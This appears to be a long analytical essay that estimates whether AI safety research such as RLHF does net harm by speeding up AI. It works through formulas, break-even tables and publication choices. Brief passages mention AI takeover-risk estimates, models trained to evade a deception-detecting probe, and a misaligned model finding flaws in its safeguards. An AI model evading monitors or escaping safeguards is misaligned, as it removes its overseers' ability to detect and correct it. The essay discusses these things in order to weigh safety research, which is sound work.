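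| Hurdle | 2027 (Mia / Will) | 2035 (Mia / Will) | 2045 (Mia / Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and different groups can cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
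| Value of the future, where 1 is close to the best possible | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia and Will disagree fivefold about how good the future is likely to be in 2027 conditions, but both put the best date in the middle. Waiting from 2027 to 2035 raises the value of the future by 29% on Mia's figures and 54% on Will's, or about 3% and 5.5% a year. Waiting another ten years then loses more than it gained on Mia's figures, and about as much on Will's. (Mia's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which makes her decline a little less steep.)

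The early gain arises because Forethought expects longer timelines to bring a slower transition, more warning, more useful AI assistance and institutions that have had years to get used to the technology. The later decline comes mainly from the growing chance that China leads. Mia puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage over other countries. If the United States does, she puts the risk at 22% in 2027, falling to 7% in 2045. When these risks are weighted by her chances of each country leading, coups in a dominant United States account for about 19 percentage points of risk in 2027, and Chinese dominance for 5. By 2045 the figures are about 2 and 25.

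The result changes if Chinese dominance would be no riskier than American dominance. When the American coup risk is applied to both countries, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration rises from 79% in 2027 to 94% in 2045. The supposed benefit of not waiting past 2035 therefore depends heavily on the political judgment that Chinese dominance would be riskier. This doesn't prove that later is always better, because views about China affect other rows too.

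A more serious problem with using the estimates as evidence about spillover is that they compare worlds where AI is easy to build with worlds where it is hard. Forethought expects a slower transition in worlds where AI arrives later, partly because each improvement is harder to make there. Cancelling a safety project would delay the same technology by a few days without making it harder to build, so it would provide only the benefits of having more time. The 3% and 5.5% are therefore much too high as estimates of what a year's delay would achieve. Mia and Will also say that if they had made the estimates on a different day, they could easily have found that the future looks best on the shortest timeline.

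### How much risk is a year worth?

In an online exchange about pausing AI, several people said how much extra risk they would accept to avoid a year's delay. Their figures seem incompatible because they were counting different things.

| Extra risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay | What it counts | The same rate for one week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | The share of people who die each year, valuing existing lives only | 135 in a million |
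| 0.1% | Deaths, the chance that events go badly wrong during the delay, and some weight on common moral intuitions | 19 in a million |
| 0.01% | A guess at what society would endorse in a direct trade between extinction risk and a year of AI's benefits | 2 in a million |
| 0.002% | Deaths only, for someone who gives great weight to the far future | 0.4 in a million |

The same person gave the 0.1% and the 0.002%. For the higher figure, they assumed that the United States was already holding AI back to deal with misalignment. In that scenario, each year of delay carried about a 1% chance of a shock, after which someone might build AI under worse government. Another participant thought that no government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year earlier, and guessed 0.01%. Much of the disagreement disappeared once the two realised they were answering different questions.

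Another person put the common-sense figure nearer 1%, citing how much people spend on healthcare and how little on preventing extinction. Someone replied that people also seem to care more about children and younger adults than about deaths in old age. Americans in their thirties die at a rate of about 0.25% a year, and halving that to allow for people's special concern for children gives roughly 0.1%. The person who made this calculation admitted that inferring moral values from spending is a doubtful method.

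Part of the 0.1% comes from worlds where alignment is hard, because worse government is especially dangerous if alignment takes careful supervision. The figure should therefore be somewhat lower if alignment is easy, though wars and pandemics during the delay would still matter.

At these rates, even a small harm could make earlier AI a net cost. On Mia's estimates, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power rises by 4 percentage points between 2027 and 2035, or about 96 in a million per week. If only a tenth of that rise comes from having more time, a project that brings AI forward by a week adds about 10 in a million to the risk of a permanent disaster. That increase is acceptable at the 0.1% rate but five times too high at the 0.01% rate, so two people could agree that alignment is easy and agree about the danger of coups, yet disagree about whether the project is worthwhile.

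### A range for the price of time

Applying the different arguments to a project requires a common unit. The most convenient is the percentage of the future's expected value lost if AI arrives a year earlier, where a 1% chance of losing everything counts as a 1% loss.

At the low end, someone who counts only existing people, expects AI to prevent nearly all deaths and sees no other harm in speed would put the loss from earlier AI at about −0.7%. Someone who gives more weight to the future but worries about wars and pandemics during the delay might put it at −0.1%. At the high end, the loss is about +1% if a quarter of the gain that Forethought's contributors expect between 2027 and 2035 comes from having more time. The quarter is a guess, and the sign could reverse if AI would otherwise arrive well after 2035.

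A reasonable range for an easy world is therefore −0.7% to +1% for each year, or about −0.013% to +0.02% for each week. Someone undecided could use a figure close to zero, but should also try both ends of the range, because most of the disagreement is about whose interests count and how well institutions would use the extra time.

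## Combining the estimates in a worked calculation

The harm a project does by speeding up AI development is its net acceleration multiplied by the harm per unit of time gained. A funder has to weigh that harm against whatever safety the project adds. Because nobody knows whether alignment is easy, the funder has to do this calculation for both the easy and the hard case, then weight the results by probability.

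### The net-value formula

The calculation uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that alignment is easy.
- *D* is the project's net acceleration, in years.
- *c*ₑ and *c*ₕ are the price of time in easy and hard worlds.
- *b*ₑ and *b*ₕ are the project's safety benefit in easy and hard worlds.

The benefits are in percentage points of the chance that the long-run future goes well, and the prices are in the same points per year. The project's net value is then

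*p*(*b*ₑ − *c*ₑ*D*) + (1 − *p*)(*b*ₕ − *c*ₕ*D*).

The net-cost claim is only about the first bracket. If *b*ₑ is zero while *c*ₑ and *D* are positive, that bracket is negative and the claim is true.

Everyday benefits, such as less insulting chatbots, barely change the long-run future, so anyone who values them has to add them separately. The earlier estimates of the value of time were percentages of the future's expected value. Treating them as percentage points overstates them slightly if a good future isn't certain, but the estimates are too rough for this to matter.

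### RLHF as an example

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose that *p* = 0.5, *b*ₑ = 0, *c*ₑ = 0.1 and *c*ₕ = 1, and that RLHF caused half of ChatGPT's effect on the timing of powerful AI. Habryka's minimum for that share was half, but the evidence points to a smaller one, so this assumption is generous to RLHF's critics. For ChatGPT's whole effect, suppose either 12 weeks, the middle of Habryka's range, or 1 week, the bottom of Christiano's.

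The benefit in hard worlds, *b*ₕ, is the hardest input to estimate. It is easier to leave it open and find the value at which the project breaks even. If ChatGPT's effect was 12 weeks, the steps are:

1. RLHF's half is 6 weeks, so *D* = 6/52 = 0.115 years.
2. If alignment is easy, the loss is 0.1 × 0.115 = 0.0115 points, or about one chance in 9,000 of losing a good future.
3. If alignment is hard, the same six weeks cost 1 × 0.115 = 0.115 points.
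4. The project breaks even when 0.5 × (−0.0115) + 0.5 × (*b*ₕ − 0.115) = 0, which gives *b*ₕ = 0.127.

For other inputs, the break-even value is

*b*ₕ = *c*ₕ*D* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*c*ₑ*D* − *b*ₑ).

| ChatGPT's effect | *D* for RLHF | Loss from speed if alignment is easy | Loss from speed if alignment is hard | Break-even *b*ₕ at *p* = 0.5 | Break-even *b*ₕ at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
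| 12 weeks | 0.115 years | 0.012 | 0.115 | 0.127 | 0.219 |
| 1 week | 0.0096 years | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

Estimates of the risk averted by one career in AI safety help show how large the required benefit of 0.127 points is. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or 0.0001 points. Its three models, which it calls extremely naive, give averages of 10, 49 and 286 microdooms averted per career. A benefit of 0.127 points in hard worlds and none in easy ones averages 0.063 points at even odds, or about 635 microdooms. That is roughly two careers' work using the highest estimate and 63 using the lowest. If ChatGPT's effect was only a week, the required benefit falls to 53 microdooms, or between a fifth of a career and five careers.

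So the required benefit isn't absurd for a project that took a team several years, but the scale can't show that RLHF achieved it. The figure of 286, for example, comes from dividing an assumed 10-point reduction in risk among 350 people.

### Which inputs matter most

In this example, the easy-world loss contributes only 9% of the break-even benefit at even odds, because the same six weeks do ten times as much harm if alignment is hard. With these values, most of the expected harm from speed comes from hard worlds until *p* passes 10/11, or about 91%. A critic who thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard and concludes that RLHF was a mistake is therefore relying mostly on the danger of misalignment.

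The easy-world term matters more when *p* is close to 1 or the value of time is high. The next table gives the break-even *b*ₕ for the 12-week case across the values of time that seemed reasonable for an easy world.

| Price of time if alignment is easy (*c*ₑ) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.231 | 1.154 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.219 |
| 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
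| −0.1 | 0.114 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| −0.7 | 0.106 | 0.035 | −0.612 |

The value of time in easy worlds has little effect on the result at *p* = 0.1, so two people who disagree about it completely can still agree about the project. At *p* = 0.9, it almost entirely determines the result. The negative figure in the last row means the project would be worthwhile even if it did 0.6 points of harm in hard worlds, because bringing AI forward would be so valuable in the easy ones. With *c*ₑ at 0.1 and *p* at 0.99, the break-even benefit rises to 1.26 points, ten times the figure at *p* = 0.5.

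The sign of *c*ₑ can also matter more than the size of *D*. At *p* = 0.9, reducing ChatGPT's effect from 12 weeks to 1 lowers the break-even benefit from 0.219 to 0.018. Keeping the 12 weeks and changing *c*ₑ from 0.1 to −0.1 lowers it to 0.012. For someone nearly sure that alignment is easy, the long argument over how many weeks were lost to RLHF was therefore less important than whether losing them was harmful at all. At *p* = 0.5, the number of weeks matters far more than the sign of *c*ₑ.

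Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development* estimates whether getting advanced AI sooner would raise or lower the risk of human extinction. It starts from a survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. The analysis spreads the other 14 points evenly over 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe advanced AI would end those dangers, so getting AI a year earlier removes 14/85 = 0.16 points of risk. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, losing one of those years adds 2.5/20 = 0.125 points. On these assumptions, a year's acceleration lowers the risk by about 0.04 points.

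If alignment is easy, the 0.125 mostly disappears and *c*ₑ is about −0.16, which is probably too favourable to speed. As Open Philanthropy pointed out, if AI would arrive in 2050 and some other dangerous technology in 2060, getting AI sooner doesn't reduce the danger from the other technology, because AI would have come first anyway. The model also counts only extinction and so omits the concentration of power that might make earlier AI worse.

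### Checking the prices against other estimates

Most published estimates average over easy and hard worlds, so they can't supply *c*ₑ or *c*ₕ directly. But they can test the average price, which is

*p* × *c*ₑ + (1 − *p*) × *c*ₕ.

In the main example, each year of delay in the arrival of powerful AI lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.55 percentage points. Open Philanthropy's figures give −0.04, meaning that delay slightly raises the risk. In an online poll about how AI risk depends on timing, one forecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% if powerful AI arrived between 2025 and 2030 and 55% if it arrived in the following decade. That is a fall of about 0.7 points a year between the midpoints of those periods.

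Ryan Greenblatt's comparison of possible responses to misalignment gives a much higher figure. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports his estimate for Plan D, roughly today's situation, as about 45%. Dividing the 38-point difference by ten years gives 3.8 points a year.

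This figure is too high for judging a single project, because the decade in Plan A comes with heavy spending on safety and governments that enforce an agreement, while a week gained by shelving a training method comes with neither. Greenblatt has also since reduced his estimate of the difference between the plans. If the 3.8 were right, RLHF would need an average benefit of 0.44 points in the 12-week case, seven times as much as in the main example, while it would need no benefit if the −0.04 were right.

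When a project's benefit is easier to guess than its speed-up, an assessor can divide the average benefit by the average harm per year of speed-up to find the break-even point. If the average benefit is 0.02 points and the average harm is 0.55 points per year, the project can bring AI forward by 0.02/0.55 years, or just under two weeks, before it does more harm than good.

### A small benefit in easy worlds

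The example has assumed that RLHF does nothing for safety if alignment is easy, but some risk could remain even then. Suppose there is still a 1% chance that a careless developer fails to apply a known technique and causes a catastrophe. If RLHF research makes the technique simpler to use and so reduces that chance by a fiftieth, *b*ₑ is 0.02 percentage points.

The first bracket is then 0.02 − 0.0115 = +0.0085, so RLHF does some net good even if alignment is easy. The break-even *b*ₕ falls only slightly at even odds, from 0.127 to 0.107, but at *p* = 0.9 it falls from 0.219 to 0.039.

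A *b*ₑ of 0.0115 points, which means removing about 1.2% of that 1% risk, exactly cancels the easy-world loss. If ChatGPT's effect was one week, removing 0.1% of the risk is enough. To show that a project did net harm in an easy world, a critic therefore has to argue that its safety benefit was almost exactly zero or that a year is worth much more than 0.1 points.

The second option is plausible. With *c*ₑ at 1, the top of the range, the project would have to remove 11.5% of the remaining risk, which is a lot for one piece of research. If models are safe by default, there may be no such risk to remove.

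### Using the same counterfactual on both sides

Replaceability reduces *b* as well as *D*, and an assessor who allows for it in only one of them can reverse the answer.

Suppose RLHF would have had a hard-world benefit of 0.2 points and a *D* of 0.115 if nobody else had been likely to develop it, but that 75% of its effect was replaceable. The other inputs are the same as in the main example.

| How the assessor applies the 75% | *b*ₕ | *D* | Net value |
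|---|---|---|---|
| To neither | 0.2 | 0.115 | +0.037 |
| To both | 0.05 | 0.029 | +0.009 |
| To the benefit only | 0.05 | 0.115 | −0.038 |
| To the acceleration only | 0.2 | 0.029 | +0.084 |

A critic and a defender could produce the last two rows from the same facts. In practice the two shares can differ, since companies may be quicker to copy what makes a chatbot pleasant than what makes it honest, but an assessor should derive both from the same account of what would have happened otherwise.

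The formula also uses the same *D* in both worlds, which may be wrong. If alignment is easy because supervised fine-tuning would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, then a company without RLHF would have had a good product anyway, so the research didn't speed things up much and *D* is smaller. This doesn't apply if RLHF was unnecessary for preventing catastrophes but important for sales.

### Averages that hide a wide spread

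The calculation uses two worlds, one easy and one hard, to represent a whole range of difficulty. This causes no error if *b*ₕ and *c*ₕ are averages over all the hard worlds, but it is easy to enter figures for one particular hard world instead. For example, someone may picture a world where alignment takes serious effort and the project helps by 0.15 points, which is above the break-even figure of 0.127. But if nobody can align advanced AI in a fifth of hard worlds, the project adds nothing in those worlds, and its average benefit is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 points, just below break-even.

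The spread between projects is wider still. One model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that 10% of people have 90% of the impact. The median career then averts 31 microdooms and the average is 286, more than a career at the 90th percentile averts. Under that model, most safety projects could be net costs while the field as a whole does a lot of good.

The probability distribution for acceleration may have the same shape, and Habryka's estimate included a small chance of an enormous effect on competition. If RLHF had a 90% chance of bringing AI forward by half a week and a 10% chance of bringing it forward by a year, the average would be 5.7 weeks, eleven times the most likely value.

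The average is the right number to enter for both *b* and *D*, because net value changes in proportion to each. Entering the average benefit with the most likely acceleration would make almost any project look good, and the reverse would make almost any project look bad.

When an average depends on a rare extreme case, it depends on the case with the least evidence. A reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* made a similar point by citing Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in 2011 against taking expected-value estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. The result of +0.009 points in the table above is too close to zero to mean anything.

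### Researchers who judge their own work

The estimates may also be biased. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, an online discussion about risks of suffering on a vast scale, one participant who had spent a lot of time on AI safety wrote that people like them are probably biased by motivated reasoning towards thinking the work does good. Christiano was estimating the harm done by his own research when he gave his figure of a few days. Critics can have a stake too. Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI, so a large effect would have proved him right.

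One precaution is to halve the benefit, double the acceleration and see whether the answer changes. With *b*ₕ at 0.3 in the 12-week example, RLHF has a net value of +0.087 points before this adjustment and −0.052 after it. The net value stays positive only if the original estimate of *b*ₕ is above 0.51, four times the break-even value. Someone inclined to condemn the research should instead double the benefit and halve the acceleration. The research then remains a net cost only if the original estimate is below 0.032.

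## Deciding whether to fund, run or publish a project

Funders rarely have good figures for a proposal's safety benefit or its net acceleration. A checklist and a fairly simple experiment can at least show whether there is any spillover to estimate, and they leave less room for wishful thinking than one overall guess.

### A checklist for researchers

The guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika includes an "x-risk sheet", a list of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential.) Six of the questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

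1. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
2. How might it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?
3. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
4. Does it help with general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
5. In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
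6. Does it improve safety by improving other capabilities?

Researchers answering Question 2 have to argue against their own work, which can reveal effects unrelated to the paper's topic. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered it for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the team had modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. The change could also help capabilities researchers, though the effect was small because other tools already gave similar speedups.

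Avoiding spillover can conflict with another question on the sheet, which is whether the approach sacrifices capabilities or economic value. If it does, companies under competitive pressure may not adopt it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and much more expensive to train. It therefore scores well on spillover, but most real-world classifiers don't use it.

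*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) includes a completed sheet for a project on RLHF. Standard RLHF methods treat everyone's feedback as equally reliable, although people know more about some parts of a task than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different specialities and used their feedback to train simple simulated machines. Asking the best-qualified teacher about each comparison, rather than a randomly chosen teacher, raised the average score from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task.

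They hoped that better reward modelling would help AI with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. But they conceded that reward modelling had already made language models more capable, and that improving it further might hasten dangerous AI or let people with less expertise train AI for antisocial purposes. They still expected a net benefit, with some uncertainty, and thought the details of their project were unlikely to change the minds of people with strong views about reward modelling in general.

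If alignment is easy, most of the benefit the researchers hoped for disappears, but the capability gain they conceded remains. The sheet required them to explain how the work reduces existential risk, but not what it is worth if there was little risk to reduce.

An admission like theirs is good evidence, since researchers have little reason to exaggerate the harm their work might do, but a denial is much weaker evidence. The six questions don't cover how large the speed-up would be or how soon someone else would have done the same work, so a funder can't estimate the net acceleration by counting answers. The sheet is more useful for finding the channels that need an estimate. A funder could also ask someone outside the team to answer question 2.

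### Measuring capabilities before and after

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend two measurements: how much a method improves its safety goal, and whether people can use it to increase general capabilities. For a language model, a team could do this in four steps:

1. Choose the general tests before starting, so that nobody can later pick the ones that show no spillover.
2. Train one copy of the model with the safety method and another with the same amount of ordinary training.
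3. Give both copies the same safety tests and general tests.
4. Report all the results, including those that didn't change.

Any extra training might change the scores, so without the second copy, the team could mistake the effect of more training for the effect of the safety method.

Small differences may be due to chance. Suppose that on a 500-question test, the safety-trained copy correctly answers 30 questions that the other copy missed, but misses 20 that the other copy answered correctly. The net gain is 10 questions, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(30 + 20) ≈ 7 questions, or 1.4 points, so the method may have had no effect on general capability.

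The correlations in *Safetywashing* can suggest which safety tests overlap with capabilities, but an experiment like this measures what a particular method did. Goodfire's hallucination training did well on a similar comparison. But InstructGPT might have done well too, since standard tests didn't capture its appeal to users. The research on induction heads would have shown no effect, because its spillover came only when other people used the idea to design H3.

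The general tests should therefore include one where people choose between the two copies' answers, since a more pleasant product can attract investment even if it is no better at mathematics. No experiment on a single model can rule out someone else borrowing the idea. The checklist works better for InstructGPT, because helpfulness and following instructions are both on its list of general goals.

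### How much spillover to accept

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks that requiring alignment researchers to prove their work has no spillover into capabilities would stop the research. He compares it to making renewable-energy researchers show that their work emits no carbon. He accepts that the distinction between alignment and capabilities can help an individual choose a project, but thinks people disagree too much about where the line is for a society to organise itself around it.

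Ngo is right that alignment research can be worth doing even if it adds to capabilities. He compares it to making solar panels, which is worthwhile if the panels save more carbon than the factory emits. But if alignment is easy, the research can be a net cost, just as a factory that makes panels for a country with all the clean power it needs emits carbon without saving any.

A funder also has to compare a project with other uses of the money. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the safety problems of later systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce the capabilities they need. Even a project with positive net value can be a poor choice if the same grant would pay for equally useful work that advances capabilities less.

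### Whether to publish

A team that has finished a project can still limit who sees the results. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argued that no single rule fits every result, and recommended comparing how easily each result could advance alignment with how easily it could advance capabilities.

| Choice | Safety benefit | Spillover | Main drawback |
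|---|---|---|---|
| Publish widely | Anyone can use the result and build on it | Anyone can use it to improve capabilities | Nobody can take it back |
| Share with a trusted group | Most of it, if the group includes the right people | Small, if members keep the secret | Newcomers and outside critics can't see it |
| Delay | Arrives later | Arrives later | Someone else may publish first |
| Withhold | Limited to the original team | Smallest, unless others find the result | Almost nobody can check it |

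Delaying publication is less useful than it looks because it reduces the benefit along with the harm. If others would find the result in a year, holding it back for six months halves both the benefit and the harm of having it early. Sharing the result only with a trusted group can work better, because it can reduce the harm by more than the benefit. For example, if wide publication has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, its net value is 4. If sharing with a trusted group keeps 70% of the benefit and causes a sixth of the harm, its net value is 6.

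Hobbhahn and Chan would at first show work with high capability potential only to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They thought fundamental insights into how networks work were the most dangerous, because they could change how developers design or train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model seemed less risky to them, and further evidence for an earlier finding seemed hardly risky at all. They warned that a few results probably account for most of the effect, so a team that has published five minor findings without causing harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless.

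*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) argued that some interpretability research should eventually be kept private. Soares didn't think the field was close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and he wanted it to grow. But he expected that if it became successful enough to matter for alignment, it would find serious capability improvements before it averted disaster, so researchers would have to go private before then. He proposed a network across organisations whose members share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance the capabilities frontier. He also said it was much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

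Secrecy has drawbacks, which Soares acknowledged. Research slows because fewer people can build on it. The field stays smaller, since newcomers can't read the work and academics need publications for their careers. Secret research also gets less scrutiny. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that people who expect to publish take more care to make their findings robust, and that readers then give them feedback.

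1a3orn, commenting on Soares's essay, thought people underestimate these costs because they imagine that one big insight will solve interpretability. If interpretability depends instead on good software tools, those tools will improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for a world in which everyone can easily look inside their models and does so. If alignment is easy and the price of time is 0.1 percentage points a year, those six months would mean a loss of 0.05 points. Across the range for that price, the result runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.35.

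Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, argued in a reply to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that a thriving academic field is worth some spillover into capabilities. He thought interpretability was still reasonably far from being dangerous, and that serious barriers to sharing it would be toxic to the field. He also thought it would be good to persuade capabilities researchers to switch to interpretability. In Hobbhahn and Chan's post, he said that choosing the right research matters more than deciding whether to publish it, and that a researcher whose result would do harm if published should probably have worked on something else.

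Nanda's view fits the record so far, in which interpretability has probably sped up AI by days at most. But he wants a large field mainly because he thinks interpretability is crucial to alignment, and Soares wants secrecy mainly because he fears running out of time to solve alignment. Both reasons are much weaker if alignment is easy. Publishing then does less harm, but the work is also less valuable, so someone should publish if they think earlier AI is better and has some reason not to if they think it is worse. The time involved is often so short that ordinary scientific benefits, such as catching mistakes, could matter more.

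Few people can be sure that alignment is easy. If easy and hard are equally likely, the terms for the hard case are usually the largest in the net-value formula, so a result that would help if alignment is hard may be worth publishing even if it would do slight harm if alignment is easy.

Company policies don't settle these cases. Anthropic's general rule against publishing capabilities research is hard to apply to an alignment method that also turns out to improve the product.

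### Three examples

Suppose a team asks a safety funder to pay for a better reward-modelling method. The method would help with general goals such as helpfulness, so by the checklist it would probably increase capabilities. If it would speed up capabilities by two weeks, but companies would have produced 80% of that effect anyway, the net acceleration is 0.4 weeks, or 0.0077 years. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each year of acceleration loses 0.1 points in easy worlds and 1 point in hard ones, the method needs a benefit of about 0.0085 points in hard worlds to break even.

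That figure counts only the safety benefit that companies would not have produced anyway. If they would have produced 80% of the method's safety benefit, its full benefit has to be five times as large, about 0.042 points. A funder should probably say no if the method mainly improves ordinary answers. The case for funding is stronger if the method targets mistakes that customers rarely notice. The team could then publish its tests for those mistakes, which would help rivals less than the full training method would.

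A probe that detects deception is a better candidate. It doesn't change the model, so its direct spillover into capabilities is probably close to zero. But developers could train against the probe and teach the model to evade it. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that this could happen with any powerful tool for detecting deception.

The team could publish the general method and its error rates, but share the finished probe and some test cases only with trusted evaluators. If alignment is easy, there is less deception to find and less reason to protect the test. The probe could still be evidence that a model is safe if the team has shown that it catches deception in models trained to deceive.

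The third proposal is for a public coding benchmark that would help governments and companies judge how dangerous a model is. Coding is already a standard capabilities task, and developers could turn the benchmark's tasks into training environments. There is no safety-trained model to compare with an ordinary one, so the funder has to estimate how much the benchmark would speed developers up. If it speeds them up by one day, as in the rough estimate for SWE-bench Verified, and a year's speed-up does 1 percentage point of harm when alignment is easy, the harm in that case is at most 27 in a million. If a year's speed-up instead does 0.7 percentage points of good, the same day is a gain of 19 in a million.

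The funder doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because keeping most of the tasks private, as METR does, is the better choice either way. Much of the benchmark's value remains even if alignment is easy, since it also helps people judge the danger of misuse. But some outsiders need access to the private tasks. OpenAI could find the unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench only because its tasks were public.

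### Speeding up useful capabilities on purpose

Some safety researchers now want to deliberately improve certain AI capabilities. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) suggest selectively improving the skills AI systems would need to reduce the risks from AI, such as reasoning about how to align and govern it. Companies train models most effectively on tasks with answers they can check, and many questions about AI risk have no such answers.

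The index, a joint project of the safety organisation Redwood Research and Anthropic, measures progress on these skills. A test of how well models judge 1,461 expert-rated arguments makes up 60% of the score, and logical consistency and decision theory make up 20% each. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Researchers have to request access to the rated arguments. Cooper and colleagues don't say why, but the restriction could help keep the arguments out of training data.

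Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a fuller argument for this approach. People may eventually have to hand safety research over to AI systems, and this would be safest when the systems are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Such systems would need to be unusually good at messy conceptual questions for their general level of ability. Forethought also thinks proposals for an international AI project should include speeding up helpful capabilities.

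Critics object that poor judgment on questions without clear answers also holds back capabilities research, so training models to improve that judgment could speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research. A supporter of the proposal replied that narrow improvements are possible. For example, someone could make a model much better at Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making it much better at the ethical debates it holds in Ainu. The supporter was more worried about skills that companies aren't already training and that a misaligned model could use to take over, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around it.

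If alignment is easy, that worry mostly disappears, but there is also much less need for automated alignment research. Better advice on misuse or international cooperation would still be valuable. A team could test the critics' objection by training a model on conceptual arguments and measuring its ability to do AI research before and after. The team would need to account for ordinary progress, because scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024.
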